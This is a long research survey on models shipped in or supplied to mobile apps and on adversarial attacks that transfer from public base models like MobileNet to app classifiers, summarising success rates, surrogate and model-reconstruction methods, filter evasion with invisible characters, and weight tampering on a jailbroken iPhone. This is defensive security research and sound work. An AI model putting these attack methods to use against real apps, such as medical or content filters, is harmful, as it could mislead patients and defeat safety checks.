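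An app can perform very differently depending on which model the phone supplies. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a developer describes running the same app on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max, both with a test version of iOS 27, and giving each the same 50 tasks. The app let the model call a tool, which is a function the model can use while working out its answer. The iPhone 16 made 222 tool calls and completed 30 tasks, while the 17 Pro Max made 67 calls and completed 49. An Apple employee confirmed that the phones used different models and said the two had "pretty different 'personalities'". The 17 Pro Max's larger model can also handle twice as much text at once, which may account for some of the difference.

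An app with a model in its package generally has the same model on every phone. When apps use a system model instead, unrelated apps on one phone share identical weights, but the same app may use different weights on another phone. Apple's two models differ but could still share flaws, since both started from the same initial training before Apple specialised them.

Developers can't keep the old model when Apple replaces it. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises them to record the old model's answers during the test period, compare them with the new ones, and write separate prompts for each version if necessary. Developers also need an alternative for users without the model, since some phones are too old to run it and users of newer ones can turn Apple Intelligence off.

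### Adapters on a frozen base

An *adapter* is a small set of additional weights that specialises a large model for a particular task. The usual method is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains small matrices that modify the network's calculations. If *W* is one of the original weight matrices, the adapted network uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*B* is tall and narrow, and *A* is short and wide, so together they contain far fewer numbers than *W*. For example, a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has about 4.2 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers, which is 1.6% of the matrix's size.

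Adapters combine aspects of the two techniques that developers use with MobileNet. The base weights stay frozen, as in feature extraction, but the adapter changes calculations throughout the network, as fine-tuning does. Two apps with different adapters can therefore behave quite differently, even though their base weights are identical.

Apple let developers train their own adapters for the system model in iOS 26. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a simple task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB and works with only one version of the system model, so developers had to train a new one when the model changed. Apple told them to keep adapters on a server so that each phone could download the one for its model version. A survey of app packages would therefore have missed both the adapters and the base model.

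Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27, according to a reply to a developer's question in Apple Developer Forums' *Adapter Training Toolkit*. Developers can still adjust the system model through prompts and tools, or choose a specialised version that Apple provides, such as the one for tagging content.

Google has moved in a similar direction. In 2024, developers could supply their own LoRA adapter for Gemini Nano, according to Google's documentation. The 2026 documentation no longer includes this option and shows the adapters as part of AICore. *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) explains that Google now trains the adapters itself. Google tests each feature in each supported language and adds an adapter if the base model needs one. Apps that use the summarising feature on the same version of Gemini Nano therefore share the base model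 and any adapter Google has added.

Separate adapters for each app would have made apps that share a system model differ more. In current systems, most of the variation between these apps comes from their prompts and how they use the model's answers.

### The models in Apple's system software

Operating systems also contain many smaller models. The census by Agyemang and colleagues covers those in Apple's Core ML format. The researchers downloaded Apple's system installation files, opened them as disks, and searched them for models. They also copied models from an older iPhone and from a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, which they had jailbroken to remove Apple's restrictions on system access.

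The total of 1,137 items includes loose weight files as well as complete models, and often includes the same model from several systems, so it is not a count of distinct models. For instance, all 22 iPad models in one format were identical to those on the iPhone. The 320 model files on the virtual phone are a better guide to how many models one device holds.

The largest group on that phone was 32 models for speech, such as those that read text aloud. Another 27 ranked search results, 22 managed power, 17 analysed sounds, 15 recognised text and 6 filtered text messages. Many of these models serve Apple's own features, and apps don't necessarily use them. But apps can use some system models indirectly, for example by using Apple's Vision framework to read the text in a picture.

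The census provides a direct example of a shared weakness. The researchers inserted invisible characters into 20 text messages and ran them through Apple's filter for Indian English. The filter's classification changed for 13 of them. The copies from the iPhone, the iPad and the virtual phone gave exactly the same results, as expected from identical files. Twenty messages are too few to estimate how often the filter would fail in practice, and the researchers tested it on a desktop computer, not in the Messages app.

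They also found 368 items with readable weights, so an attacker can often study a system model without breaking any encryption. Changing a model on someone's phone is much harder, because Apple seals the system files and checks the seal when the phone starts. On the jailbroken phone, the researchers bypassed this protection and changed the predictions of two models by editing a few weights. They found no further check when the system loaded the altered files.

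The researchers sent Apple three reports, one about a model that crashes the app loading it and two about leaks of internal information. Apple declined all three because none of the problems crossed a security boundary, and the researchers agreed. They did not report the message filter's errors or the missing check on weights.

### Apps that download an open-weight model

An app can also download a language model and run it instead of using the operating system's. *Less Is More* describes how one developer, William Oliveira, did this over five days in April 2026 for Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game. The model writes hints for the player.

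Oliveira considered seven models but ran only three: Gemma 4 E2B, Gemma 3 1B and Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B. He skipped the other four, which ranged from 1.6 to 3.9 GB, because each would take 10 to 30 minutes to download and he might reject it within hours. On the second day he replaced Gemma 3 1B with the smaller Qwen model. The final version offers Gemma 4 E2B for phones with at least 8 GB of memory and Qwen3 0.6B for those with at least 2 GB.

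He adapted the models mainly by rewriting the prompts and simplifying the task. At first the model was supposed to generate a complete puzzle, including the word, its category and five hints, but it often got the format wrong or chose words of the wrong length. In the final version, the app takes the word from a prepared list and the model writes three short hints. If the model fails, the app produces hints without it.

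Oliveira rejected Gemini Nano because it runs only on certain phones and doesn't let developers choose the model. He also writes that Google's prompt function has no settings for how the model selects words. This seems to be a mistake, because the Android Developers Blog had published example code in October 2025 that sets two of them, temperature and top-K. His other two reasons still hold, especially for a game meant to run on cheaper phones.

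Other apps that download the same file have identical weights, just as they would if they had all copied the same MobileNet into their packages. But a publisher can offer one model in several versions. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a version of Gemma 4 E2B that Google made for the chip in Pixel phones. A survey that compared only file hashes could miss that this version is related to the general one.

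Palabrita shows how the download route works, but a single app gives no indication of how common it is.

### How the three arrangements compare

| | File in the app package | Model downloaded by the app | Model supplied by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a survey of packages count it? | Yes, if the file is readable | Only indirectly, from the software that runs the model | Only indirectly, from code that calls the system model |
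| Are the weights identical across apps? | Yes, if the apps contain the same file | Yes, if the apps download the same file | Yes, on phones with the same model version |
| Who can correct a flaw in the model? | The app's developer, sometimes with a new version from a supplier | The app's developer, usually with a new version from the publisher | Google or Apple |
| How fast can a correction reach users? | After the developer releases an update and users install it | After the developer changes the download and phones fetch the new file | After Google or Apple releases an update and the phone installs it |

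For the second and third arrangements, a survey could search an app's code for the relevant software, much as the earlier surveys searched for frameworks. The result would be less certain on Apple devices, because finding the Foundation Models framework in an app would not prove that it uses Apple's model, or any model on the phone. According to Apple's *What’s new in AI & machine learning*, apps can now use the framework with other models too, including cloud models such as Claude.

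A system model may be the easiest to correct, because one company can replace it for every app. Google has already changed Gemini Nano on phones that people owned, without app developers having to supply a new model. In July 2026, ケータイ Watch's *Pixel 9/10のAI処理が50％高速化* (2026) reported that Google had sped up text generation on the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 with a new method, by more than 50% on the Pixel 9. Google and Apple can also adjust the filters around a model, which may stop a harmful answer without changing the weights.

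Such a correction may still not reach everyone at once. Google has at least three versions of Gemini Nano in use and might have to correct each one separately. Apple's language model changes only when the user installs a new version of the system, so someone who stays on iOS 26.3 keeps the older model. Apple can update some of its smaller models without a system update, but not others.

The company may not update a model even when it can. Agyemang and colleagues copied six message-filter files from the iPhone with iOS 16.7, and four were identical to files in iOS 26.1. Any flaw in those four files would therefore be present in both versions.

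With a downloaded model, how quickly users get a new version depends more on the app's developer. Oliveira could switch models by changing a setting, but users would have to download another 614 MB or 2.6 GB. A new release from Google or Alibaba would not reach Palabrita's players until he adopted it. If he stopped maintaining the game, they could be left with the old model indefinitely, as they could with a model included in the app package.

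## Whether apps with a common base model share adversarial weaknesses

Apps with a common public base share some weaknesses, but fewer than their identical layers might suggest. Pictures altered to fool the public model also fooled the apps' models in about a quarter of attempts in one study and a third in another. Researchers succeeded much more often when they built a separate surrogate model for each app or reconstructed the app's own model. Reconstruction works just as well on a model with no known public base.

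### How a weakness can pass from the base to the app

The backbone *f* turns a picture *x* into a row of numbers *f*(*x*), called features, from which the final classifier computes its answer. If two developers freeze the same backbone, an altered picture *x*′ changes the features in both apps by the same amount:

*d* = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)

Suppose one app's classifier chooses between two categories, and *v* is the difference between its weights for the correct category and its weights for the other one. Leaving out the constant, the app answers correctly if *v* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. The altered picture fools it if

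*v* · *d* < −*v* · *f*(*x*)

The change in the features must therefore be large enough, and in a direction that matters to this particular classifier. An attack on the original MobileNet might alter a picture so that the network confuses two breeds of dog. The same alteration may make little difference to a classifier that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. But an alteration that makes the features nothing like those of the original picture will probably fool most classifiers.

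*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) points out that attacks prepared on the base model rely on the app's feature extractor still being similar to the public one, and says that changing the extractor considerably is the most effective defence. Fine-tuning for a task very different from the original should also help, since the directions that matter to the two classifiers will have less in common.

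Quantization and image resizing, both common on phones, can also hinder attacks built on the public model. Quantization makes the features computed by the app's model slightly different from the public model's, and resizing can average away the tiny alterations an attacker makes to a picture.

### Ten app models attacked through MobileNet

Huang, Hu and Chen tested attacks on ten models from real apps that they had traced to MobileNet V1 or V2. For each model, they found ten pictures on the internet and altered them with eleven attack methods, once using the closest public model as the surrogate and once using a random one. Two researchers then looked at the results, and any alteration they could see counted as a failure.

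With the right base model, 23% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7% with the random one. The right base model did at least as well in 109 of the 110 combinations of model and attack method. The most successful method averaged 40% and the least successful 8%.

The next table lists each model's average over the eleven methods and the study's similarity score between the app's model and its public base.

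| What the model identifies | Similarity | Success with the right base | Success with a random base | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancers | 98% | 57% | 31% | 26 |
| Pokémon | 97% | 45% | 20% | 25 |
| Scenes | 81% | 28% | 2% | 26 |
| Plants | 75% | 27% | 15% | 12 |
| ImageNet categories | 48% | 26% | 0% | 26 |
| Products | 47% | 12% | 0% | 12 |
| Flowers | 47% | 10% | 0% | 10 |
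| Actors | 46% | 8% | 0% | 8 |
| Road conditions | 45% | 7% | 0% | 7 |
| Spoiled fruit | 30% | 4% | 0% | 4 |

Huang, Hu and Chen report a correlation of 0.93 between an app model's similarity to its public base model and the success of attacks built from that base. They conclude that models closer to their base are more vulnerable. However, similarity also has a correlation of 0.86 with the success of attacks built from a randomly chosen base model, which can't be due to inherited weights.

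Some of these successes may not be due to the attacks. With a random base, the Pokémon model got exactly two of its ten pictures wrong under all eleven methods, and the skin cancer model got three wrong under ten of them. Such different methods would be unlikely to give such uniform results, so the models probably misclassify those pictures even when they are unaltered, but the paper doesn't report the models' accuracy on the originals.

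Subtracting the random-base rate removes most of this problem. The correlation between similarity and the remaining difference is 0.76. The difference is 26 points for both the skin cancer model, which is 98% similar to its base, and the ImageNet model, which is only 48% similar.

The ImageNet model is the file from Image Checker that appears to be an unmodified copy of Google's, so the mistake may be in its similarity score. Without this model, the correlation for the difference rises back to 0.93. Because removing one file changes the result this much, the sample can't establish how closely similarity and vulnerability are related.

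The broader pattern is more convincing. The three models that are more than 80% similar to their base gained 25 or 26 points from the right surrogate. Excluding Image Checker, the five models that are less than 50% similar gained between 4 and 12 points. This difference is to be expected if frozen layers pass on weaknesses, although the experiment used only 100 original pictures.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an app's developer changed the public model much. If Image Checker's model is an unmodified MobileNet, the surrogate and the target were almost the same network, yet the attacks worked only 26% of the time. The alterations to the images may have been too faint to fool even the public model reliably, or the 8-bit quantization indicated by the file's name may have weakened their effect.

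### Surrogates made for each app

Huang and Chen compared attacks from the base model alone with attacks from a surrogate adapted to the target. They first trained their own target models, so they knew exactly how each was related to its base. For each test they chose one category, such as bougainvillea, and collected 50 pictures of it that the target classified correctly. This avoids the doubt about the earlier study.

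The adapted surrogate was the two-way classifier described earlier, retrained from the public model with the same layers frozen as in the target. The basic version learned to tell the chosen category from an arbitrary one, and an improved version replaced the arbitrary category with the one the target most often confused with the chosen category. The table shows the success rates for targets made by feature extraction.

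| Target model | Base alone | Adapted surrogate | Improved surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, from MobileNetV2 | 14% | 36% | 44% |
| Flowers, from Inception V3 | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| Flowers, from ResNet50V2 | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Everyday objects, from MobileNetV2 | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Traffic signs, from MobileNetV2 | 34% | 72% | 78% |

ResNet50V2 is a larger image network. Four of the paper's experiments include the flower test with MobileNetV2, with the same settings. The base alone succeeded in 14% of cases in three of them and 22% in the fourth, while the improved surrogate succeeded in 44% to 48%. Differences of a few points in the table could therefore be chance, but the gap between the base alone and the adapted surrogates is too large and consistent to be chance.

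In every row, attacks built on the base model alone succeeded less than half as often as those built on the improved surrogate, so most of the success came from adapting the attack to the target. An attacker who used the public MobileNet to alter one set of pictures and tried them on many apps would usually fail. To do better, the attacker would have to choose a category, collect suitable pictures and train a new surrogate for each app.

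The public base may still matter, because the adapted surrogates also contained it. Huang and Chen didn't test a surrogate with the right categories but the wrong base, so their results can't show how much of the improvement depended on sharing the target's frozen layers.

They also tested whether deeper fine-tuning protects a model. Using the flower pictures, they retrained the classifier and between 10 and 60 of MobileNetV2's 154 backbone layers. Attacks using the basic adapted surrogate succeeded in 50% to 58% of cases, compared with 36% when the whole backbone was frozen. The surrogate followed the target's changes because they retrained it to the same depth. Partial retraining may weaken attacks from the original base model, but it did not protect against an attacker who could tell from the model file which layers the developer had changed.

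#### The 38 apps

The same paper reports successful attacks on 38 (72%) of 53 real apps with fine-tuned models. Huang and Chen attacked each app separately, using a surrogate model adapted to it, so the result shows that many of the apps were vulnerable, but not that a single altered picture could fool them all.

The paper counts an app as fooled if altered pictures deceive it without people noticing the change, but sets no minimum for the share of pictures that must succeed. The 15 failures are also weak evidence of how resistant the models were. Some apps had no label file, so the researchers couldn't choose a category. For others, such as a prostate cancer app, they couldn't find enough pictures to train a surrogate.

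Three apps have detailed results, each based on 50 pictures:

- The skin cancer app misread 94% of altered melanoma pictures. In the example shown in the paper, it told the user that the skin was healthy.
- The traffic sign app misread 76% of altered stop signs.
- The banknote reader misread 56% of altered 500-rupee notes.

The paper compares these results with the 2021 method, which used only the base model. For the traffic sign and banknote apps, the stated improvements imply that the older method reached 23%. This figure is probably the 2021 study's overall average rather than the result of a new test on the two apps, since 23% of 50 pictures would be 11.5 pictures.

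For the skin cancer app, the comparison implies a success rate of 60% from the base alone. If this was a real test, the result is surprising, because the app's developer hadn't frozen any layers. Brief retraining may have left most weights close to their public values, preserving the weaknesses. The model may also have been easy to fool from any starting point, like the skin cancer model in the 2021 study. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right without a test from a random base.

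### What stood in the way of standard attacks

Researchers usually develop attacks on well-documented models and datasets. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried standard attacks on models extracted from apps, whether or not these had a public base. Of the 245 distinct models they extracted, they could attack only 16 (6.5%) without additional work. With their own tools, they could attack 116 (47%).

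The first figure is low mainly because the methods could not be applied to most of the models, as this breakdown shows:

| What the researchers had to do first | Models | Successfully attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 16 |
| Work out the input format and preprocessing | 156 | 80 |
| Copy the decrypted model from a running app | 27 | 7 |
| Send pictures through the app and observe the answers | 41 | 13 |

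Attacking a model requires knowing its input image size, how the app adjusts the pixel values and what each output means. This information is often in the app's code instead of the model file, so Deng and colleagues wrote a tool that traces data through the app to and from the model. For models they couldn't run outside the app, they had to rely on the app's output.

At least one attack method succeeded against 16 of the 21 models that needed no preparation, so app models are not necessarily more robust than those in laboratories, but they are harder to test. A model counts towards the 47% if any one of up to nine methods succeeds, which makes the figure a generous measure of vulnerability. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 6% of its range, three times the limit that Huang, Hu and Chen set for the Fast Gradient Sign Method, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable.

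For models that were encrypted or ran on closed software, Deng and colleagues sent images to each app's model and trained a substitute on the outputs. Adversarial examples from these substitutes fooled 12 of 68 models. The researchers started from ResNet152, a large public network, rather than from the base of each app's model, so this is roughly what an attacker could expect without knowing the base. Two other methods that use only a model's outputs fooled 12 and 13 of the same 68 models.

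Quantization gave some protection. The team made quantized copies of 20 unquantized models from apps. At the largest alteration in this test, 2% of the pixel range, attacks succeeded 5% to 10% less often on the copies. The reduction was only 1% to 2% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to find a small alteration. The paper attributes the protection partly to gradient masking, in which rounding hides the direction an attacker should follow, although the model may still make the same kinds of mistake.

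Deng and colleagues also found that adversarial examples from unquantized models transferred poorly to quantized ones. This especially affects attacks through a public base model, which may have 32-bit weights while the app's version has 8-bit weights. About two fifths of the model files that the team could load were quantized. An attacker could avoid part of the problem by using a quantized public model, if one exists.

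### Attacks that don't need the public base

Because .tflite files don't provide gradients, Hu and colleagues rebuilt the model in PyTorch, a framework that supports training. They read the structure and weights from the file, created the same network, and copied in the weights layer by layer. They could then compute the target model's own gradients.

Researchers tested ten models that each occur in both the Android and iPhone versions of an app. They first checked that the app recognised the original pictures. They then rebuilt each Android model, used the rebuilt model to alter the pictures with ten attack methods, and tried the altered pictures on both versions. On average, 72% of the altered pictures fooled the Android model and 70% fooled the iPhone model. Pictures altered using the closest public model fooled the iPhone models only 34% of the time.

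The 34% success rate covers only the eight models with a known public base. On the same eight, attacks that used the rebuilt models succeeded 71% of the time on Android and 69% on the iPhone, so using the target's own weights roughly doubled the success rate.

The two models without a known public base, which identify gender and nudity, were among the easiest to fool. On Android, the attacks succeeded in 82% and 76% of cases. Two models are too few to conclude that such models are weaker, but not having a known public base didn't protect these two.

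The iPhone results also show that weaknesses can survive conversion to another format. Adversarial images made using the Android models fooled the Core ML versions almost as often. In the bird identification app Merlin, the success rate fell only from 78% to 76%, even though the file names suggest that the iPhone model was one version newer than the Android model.

An attacker who can read the app's model file can use the public base to avoid rebuilding the model, but the resulting attacks are weaker. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe two newer tools, REOM and TIM, that automate the rebuilding. TIM also recovers the code that prepares the app's input. These tools make it less useful for attackers to know which public model an app's model came from. The public base is still useful when the app's model is encrypted or on a server and the attacker knows or can guess which base it came from.

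All these success rates apply only if the altered picture reaches the model unchanged. In most apps, the user takes or chooses the picture. Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider control over this input a strong assumption and list delivering altered pictures as an unsolved problem for attackers. Someone who wanted to mislead a patient's skin cancer app would have to get an altered picture into it, for example by sending the patient an image file. The attack is easier when the attacker is the user, such as someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an app's filter.

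### Laboratory studies of transfer from a base

The idea of attacking a model through its public base is several years older than the app studies. Huang and Chen describe a 2018 attack by Wang and colleagues, published as *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, that altered a picture until its features resembled those of a picture from another category, so that a classifier on the same backbone would confuse the two. According to Huang and Chen, this worked only if the developer had left the backbone unchanged. Laboratory studies can vary how two models are related more systematically than studies of real apps can.

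Later attacks needed less information. Rezaei and Liu showed in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) that an attacker who knows only the public model can mislead a classifier that uses it as a feature extractor. Abdelkader and colleagues reached a similar result in *Headless Horseman* (2020), attacking models without knowing their classification layer. Ban and Dong extended the idea to fine-tuned models in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). Mamede, Neto and Sequeira cite that paper in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) as evidence that attacks on a pretrained network can remain effective after others adapt it.

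#### The effect of full retraining

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones, updating only the new classification layers in some and every weight in others. They then attacked each classifier with surrogate models from the same backbone, varying how much the attacker knew about the target, and made about 20,000 comparisons.

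Of the things an attacker might know about the target, whether the developer had retrained the backbone mattered most, the dataset came second, and the number of new classification layers mattered least. When the backbone was frozen, attacks built on surrogate models were almost as successful as attacks that used the target's own weights. Full retraining made the surrogate attacks much less effective, and knowing more about the target then hardly helped. Surrogate attacks also worked less well on specialised datasets of pets and flowers than on general images.

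The researchers also tried an attack that used only the public backbone. It altered a picture to make its features as different as possible from the original's, without targeting any category. They report that this was highly effective even against fully retrained models, and more effective than almost all the surrogates.

This result qualifies the low success rates that Huang and Chen found when they attacked apps using the base model alone. Their attack tried to change the public model's answer, which is one of the ImageNet categories. An attack on the features tries to make *d* large in any direction, so it depends less on which categories the app uses. The base model alone may therefore be more useful to an attacker than the 4% to 34% rates suggest, although no one appears to have compared the two attacks on the same app models.

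The claim that the backbone attack beats a "strong" black-box method needs some caution, because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed that method only ten queries per picture, while they state that such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. Every surrogate also came from the same backbone as its target, so the study shows how retraining affects transfer, but not how much worse an unrelated backbone would have done.

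#### Common pretraining without common weights

Mamede and colleagues made the missing comparison using deepfake detectors, which are models that identify faces generated or manipulated with AI. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training pictures. For each detector, they used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fake pictures, then tested the altered pictures on all the other detectors.

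The alterations worked almost every time on the detector used to prepare them. They worked on another detector in 7% of cases with AutoAttack and 20% with CW-EOT, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. The next table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the two detectors shared a particular feature, with the other features held constant.

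| What the two detectors have in common | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training pictures | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The second row is the most relevant to public base models. Mamede and colleagues conclude that training a detector for its new task doesn't erase weaknesses from pretraining. But in most of the pairs behind this row, the two networks have different architectures, so they can't have inherited the same weights. Networks can apparently learn similar weaknesses from the same pretraining images. Two apps with different public bases may therefore also share weaknesses if both bases were pretrained on ImageNet.

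The effect is probably smaller among apps than among these detectors. All 60 detectors perform the same task, detecting fake faces, while one app identifies flowers and another reads road signs. In the 2021 app study, attacks built on a random public model fooled the apps' models only 7% of the time, and some of those cases were probably errors the models would have made without an attack. The detector results also come from only one training run per combination.

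An attacker who can try many surrogates has a much better chance of fooling the target. Mamede and colleagues calculated how often at least one alteration, made with any eligible detector and either method, would succeed. The rate was 64% even after they excluded detectors with the target's architecture or its full set of training pictures. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the attacker can find out which alteration works. Still, it suggests that an unusual base model wouldn't protect an app from someone who can test pictures on their own copy of it.

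Newer attacks are designed to give the attacker more control over a model's output. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes an attacker who has only a public pretrained network and knows nothing about the models others have built from it. The attacker must alter an input so that those models give an answer chosen in advance, even after fine-tuning. This is harder than causing an arbitrary error, which counted as success in most of the app experiments. It is also a more serious threat, since an attacker usually gains more from having a forged document accepted than from having it misclassified as something unrelated.

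### Inherited robustness

Frozen layers can also pass on resistance to attack. If a backbone gives almost the same features for an altered picture as for the original, *d* is small, and a new classifier will usually give the right answer. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi and colleagues (2020) trained new classifiers on top of backbones that already resisted adversarial examples, and found that the new models inherited the resistance. Much of it also survived when they retrained the whole network using methods designed to preserve what it had already learned.

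The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. Deng and colleagues applied this to 20 models from real apps. Attack success fell by 37.5% on average, and the training took 2.8 hours per model. Compressing or slightly changing the pictures before the model processed them reduced attack success by 17% and needed no retraining. Both methods can make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Deng and colleagues found no evidence that any app in their collection used such defences.

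If the publisher of a base model trained it adversarially, developers who train only a new classifier could benefit without extra work. The protection would be weakest for developers who retrain many layers without taking care to preserve it. Mamede and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much a resistant base would reduce the transfer of attacks between models built from it.

In the 2021 app study, Huang, Hu and Chen recommend changing a public model's structure and weights as much as possible. That makes it harder to attack an app through the public model, but doesn't help if the attacker can rebuild the finished model from its file. Huang and Chen instead suggest using several models with different bases and combining their outputs by vote, so that an alteration that fools one may not fool the others. This would take more storage and computing time on the phone, and the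 results for deepfake detectors suggest that the models would need different pretraining data as well as different architectures.

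## Whether the reuse amounts to a monoculture

A *monoculture* is a population of systems so alike that one flaw can make many of them fail together. The fine-tuned models in Android apps come from only a few public designs, but no one has measured whether the apps fail together. The clearest candidates are finished models that one supplier sells to dozens of developers or that the operating system provides to every app.

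### The argument about Microsoft

The monoculture comparison comes from farming. Irish farmers in the 1840s planted only one variety of potato, and a single disease destroyed the crop. In September 2003, seven security specialists applied the idea to computers in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that software monocultures are dangerous and that Microsoft's was the most dangerous of all.

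In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Daniel Geer explains that an attack on one computer turns it into an attacker of others. The attack spreads most easily when all computers are alike, because the attacking program only has to find machines it hasn't reached yet. That part of the argument doesn't apply to image classifiers in apps. A skin cancer app that misreads an altered picture doesn't pass it on to other phones, so the attacker has to deliver the picture every time.

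The report drew objections about cost. Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that an airline standardises its aircraft to make them cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, rather than buying as many types as possible in case one has a design fault. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed about the risk but found the report unsatisfactory. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, conceded that escaping the monoculture would be neither cheap nor easy.

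A month before the report, Crispin Cowan (2003) argued on the Bugtraq mailing list that using two different systems protects well against random faults, which rarely hit both at once. But an intelligent attacker can defeat both with about twice the effort, and the defender also pays about twice as much to run them.

Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later qualified its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He notes that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still had different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs. He adds that real diversity needs hundreds of varieties, whereas a company can afford two or three. His point about differences between computers also applies to apps, since two apps with the same model may prepare pictures or check the model's answer differently.

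### Shared algorithms and shared components

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They show that it can do harm even without an attack or other shock.

In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a common vendor. If both use the vendor, the second firm hires from the same list, including any mistakes in it, rather than from a separate ranking of its own. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, there is always some vendor ranking that both firms would choose, even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it.

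How much this matters depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither result carries over directly to mobile apps, because an app that identifies flowers and one that identifies skin lesions don't compete the way employers compete for candidates. But the incentive is similar, since a developer chooses the base model that works best for one app and has no reason to consider whether thousands of other developers have chosen it too.

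*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to systems that are similar but not identical. Its *component-sharing hypothesis* is that systems that share parts, such as training data or a base model, will more often fail the same people.

Their experiments support the hypothesis for shared training data. Models trained on the same examples generally failed together more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, even though their average error rates were nearly the same. A survey of apps' accuracy would therefore not reveal a monoculture.

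The results for base models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained one classifier to detect earrings in photographs of celebrities and another to detect necklaces. They built such pairs in three ways, by extracting features from CLIP (a public image model), by fine-tuning CLIP, and by training the same architecture from scratch. The hypothesis predicts that the models trained from scratch should fail together least. Instead, they failed together most, and the fine-tuned models failed together least. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch learned peculiarities of the small celebrity dataset, and that CLIP's broader training helped the other models avoid this.

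A test with text compared ways of adapting a base model but included no models trained from scratch. Feature extraction produced the most joint failures. A method that left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged produced about as many joint failures as full fine-tuning, which changed all the weights. The share of identical weights, which the app studies use to trace a model's origin, may therefore be a poor predictor of whether models fail together. The test measured ordinary errors, and the results may differ for deliberate attacks.

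### How concentrated the bases are

Economists measure the concentration of a market by squaring each firm's share and adding up the results. The same index works for base models:

*C* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of models built on base *i*. The index *C* is 1 if every model has the same base. Its inverse, 1/*C*, is the number of equally common bases that would give the same concentration.

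Huang and Chen traced their 56 fine-tuned models to seven groups of bases, with 24, 17, 9, 2, 2, 1 and 1 models. The squares of these numbers add up to 956, and dividing by 56² gives 0.305, or about 3.3 equally common bases. The 43 models from the 2021 study give almost the same result, 0.314. The index depends heavily on what counts as one base:

| Grouping of the 56 models | Index | Equivalent number of bases |
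|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chen's seven groups | 0.305 | 3.3 |
| MobileNet classifiers split evenly between V1 and V2 | 0.213 | 4.7 |
| SSD detectors added to the MobileNet classifiers | 0.443 | 2.3 |
| SSD and DeepLab models added to the MobileNet classifiers | 0.800 | 1.2 |

The even split in the second row is only an illustration, because Huang and Chen report one total for both versions. MobileNet also comes in several widths with separately trained weights, so the number of bases could be even higher. But the SSD detectors have a MobileNet backbone, and the DeepLab models may have one. Grouping these models with the MobileNet classifiers is reasonable for counting the designs developers use, but less so for assessing inherited weaknesses, because a detector's backbone may have quite different weights from the classifier's.

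The index also leaves out 169 models that matched nothing on TensorFlow Hub, and including them could change it greatly. If each of the 169 had its own base, the 225 models other than Google's ready-made files would be as varied as if they were split evenly among 45 bases. If all 169 shared one unknown base, that number would be 1.7.

Concentration is much higher among suppliers. If Google's 1,120 unmodified files count as one source, the 1,345 models in the crawl are as concentrated as models split evenly among about 1.4 sources. Those files include separate models for faces, barcodes and text, so a flaw in one wouldn't necessarily affect the others. Counting them as four equally common files instead raises that figure to between five and six.

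### How often apps fail together

A concentrated population is only a monoculture in the sense that matters here if its members fail together. Bommasani and colleagues measure this by comparing the observed rate of joint failure with the rate expected by chance. For *k* apps with individual failure rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the ratio is

*R* = (share of inputs on which all *k* apps fail) / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)

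Suppose an attacker tries the same altered pictures on three apps, and each app misreads 10% of them. If the failures were independent, all three apps would misread 0.1% of the pictures. If all three actually misread 3%, *R* is 30. *R* would reach its maximum of 100 if all three misread exactly the same pictures.

The maximum possible *R* falls as attacks succeed more often. If two apps each misread 70% of the pictures, they would both misread the same picture 49% of the time by chance. They can't both misread more than 70%, so *R* can't exceed 70/49, or 1.43. Ratios are therefore comparable only between groups of the same size with similar failure rates.

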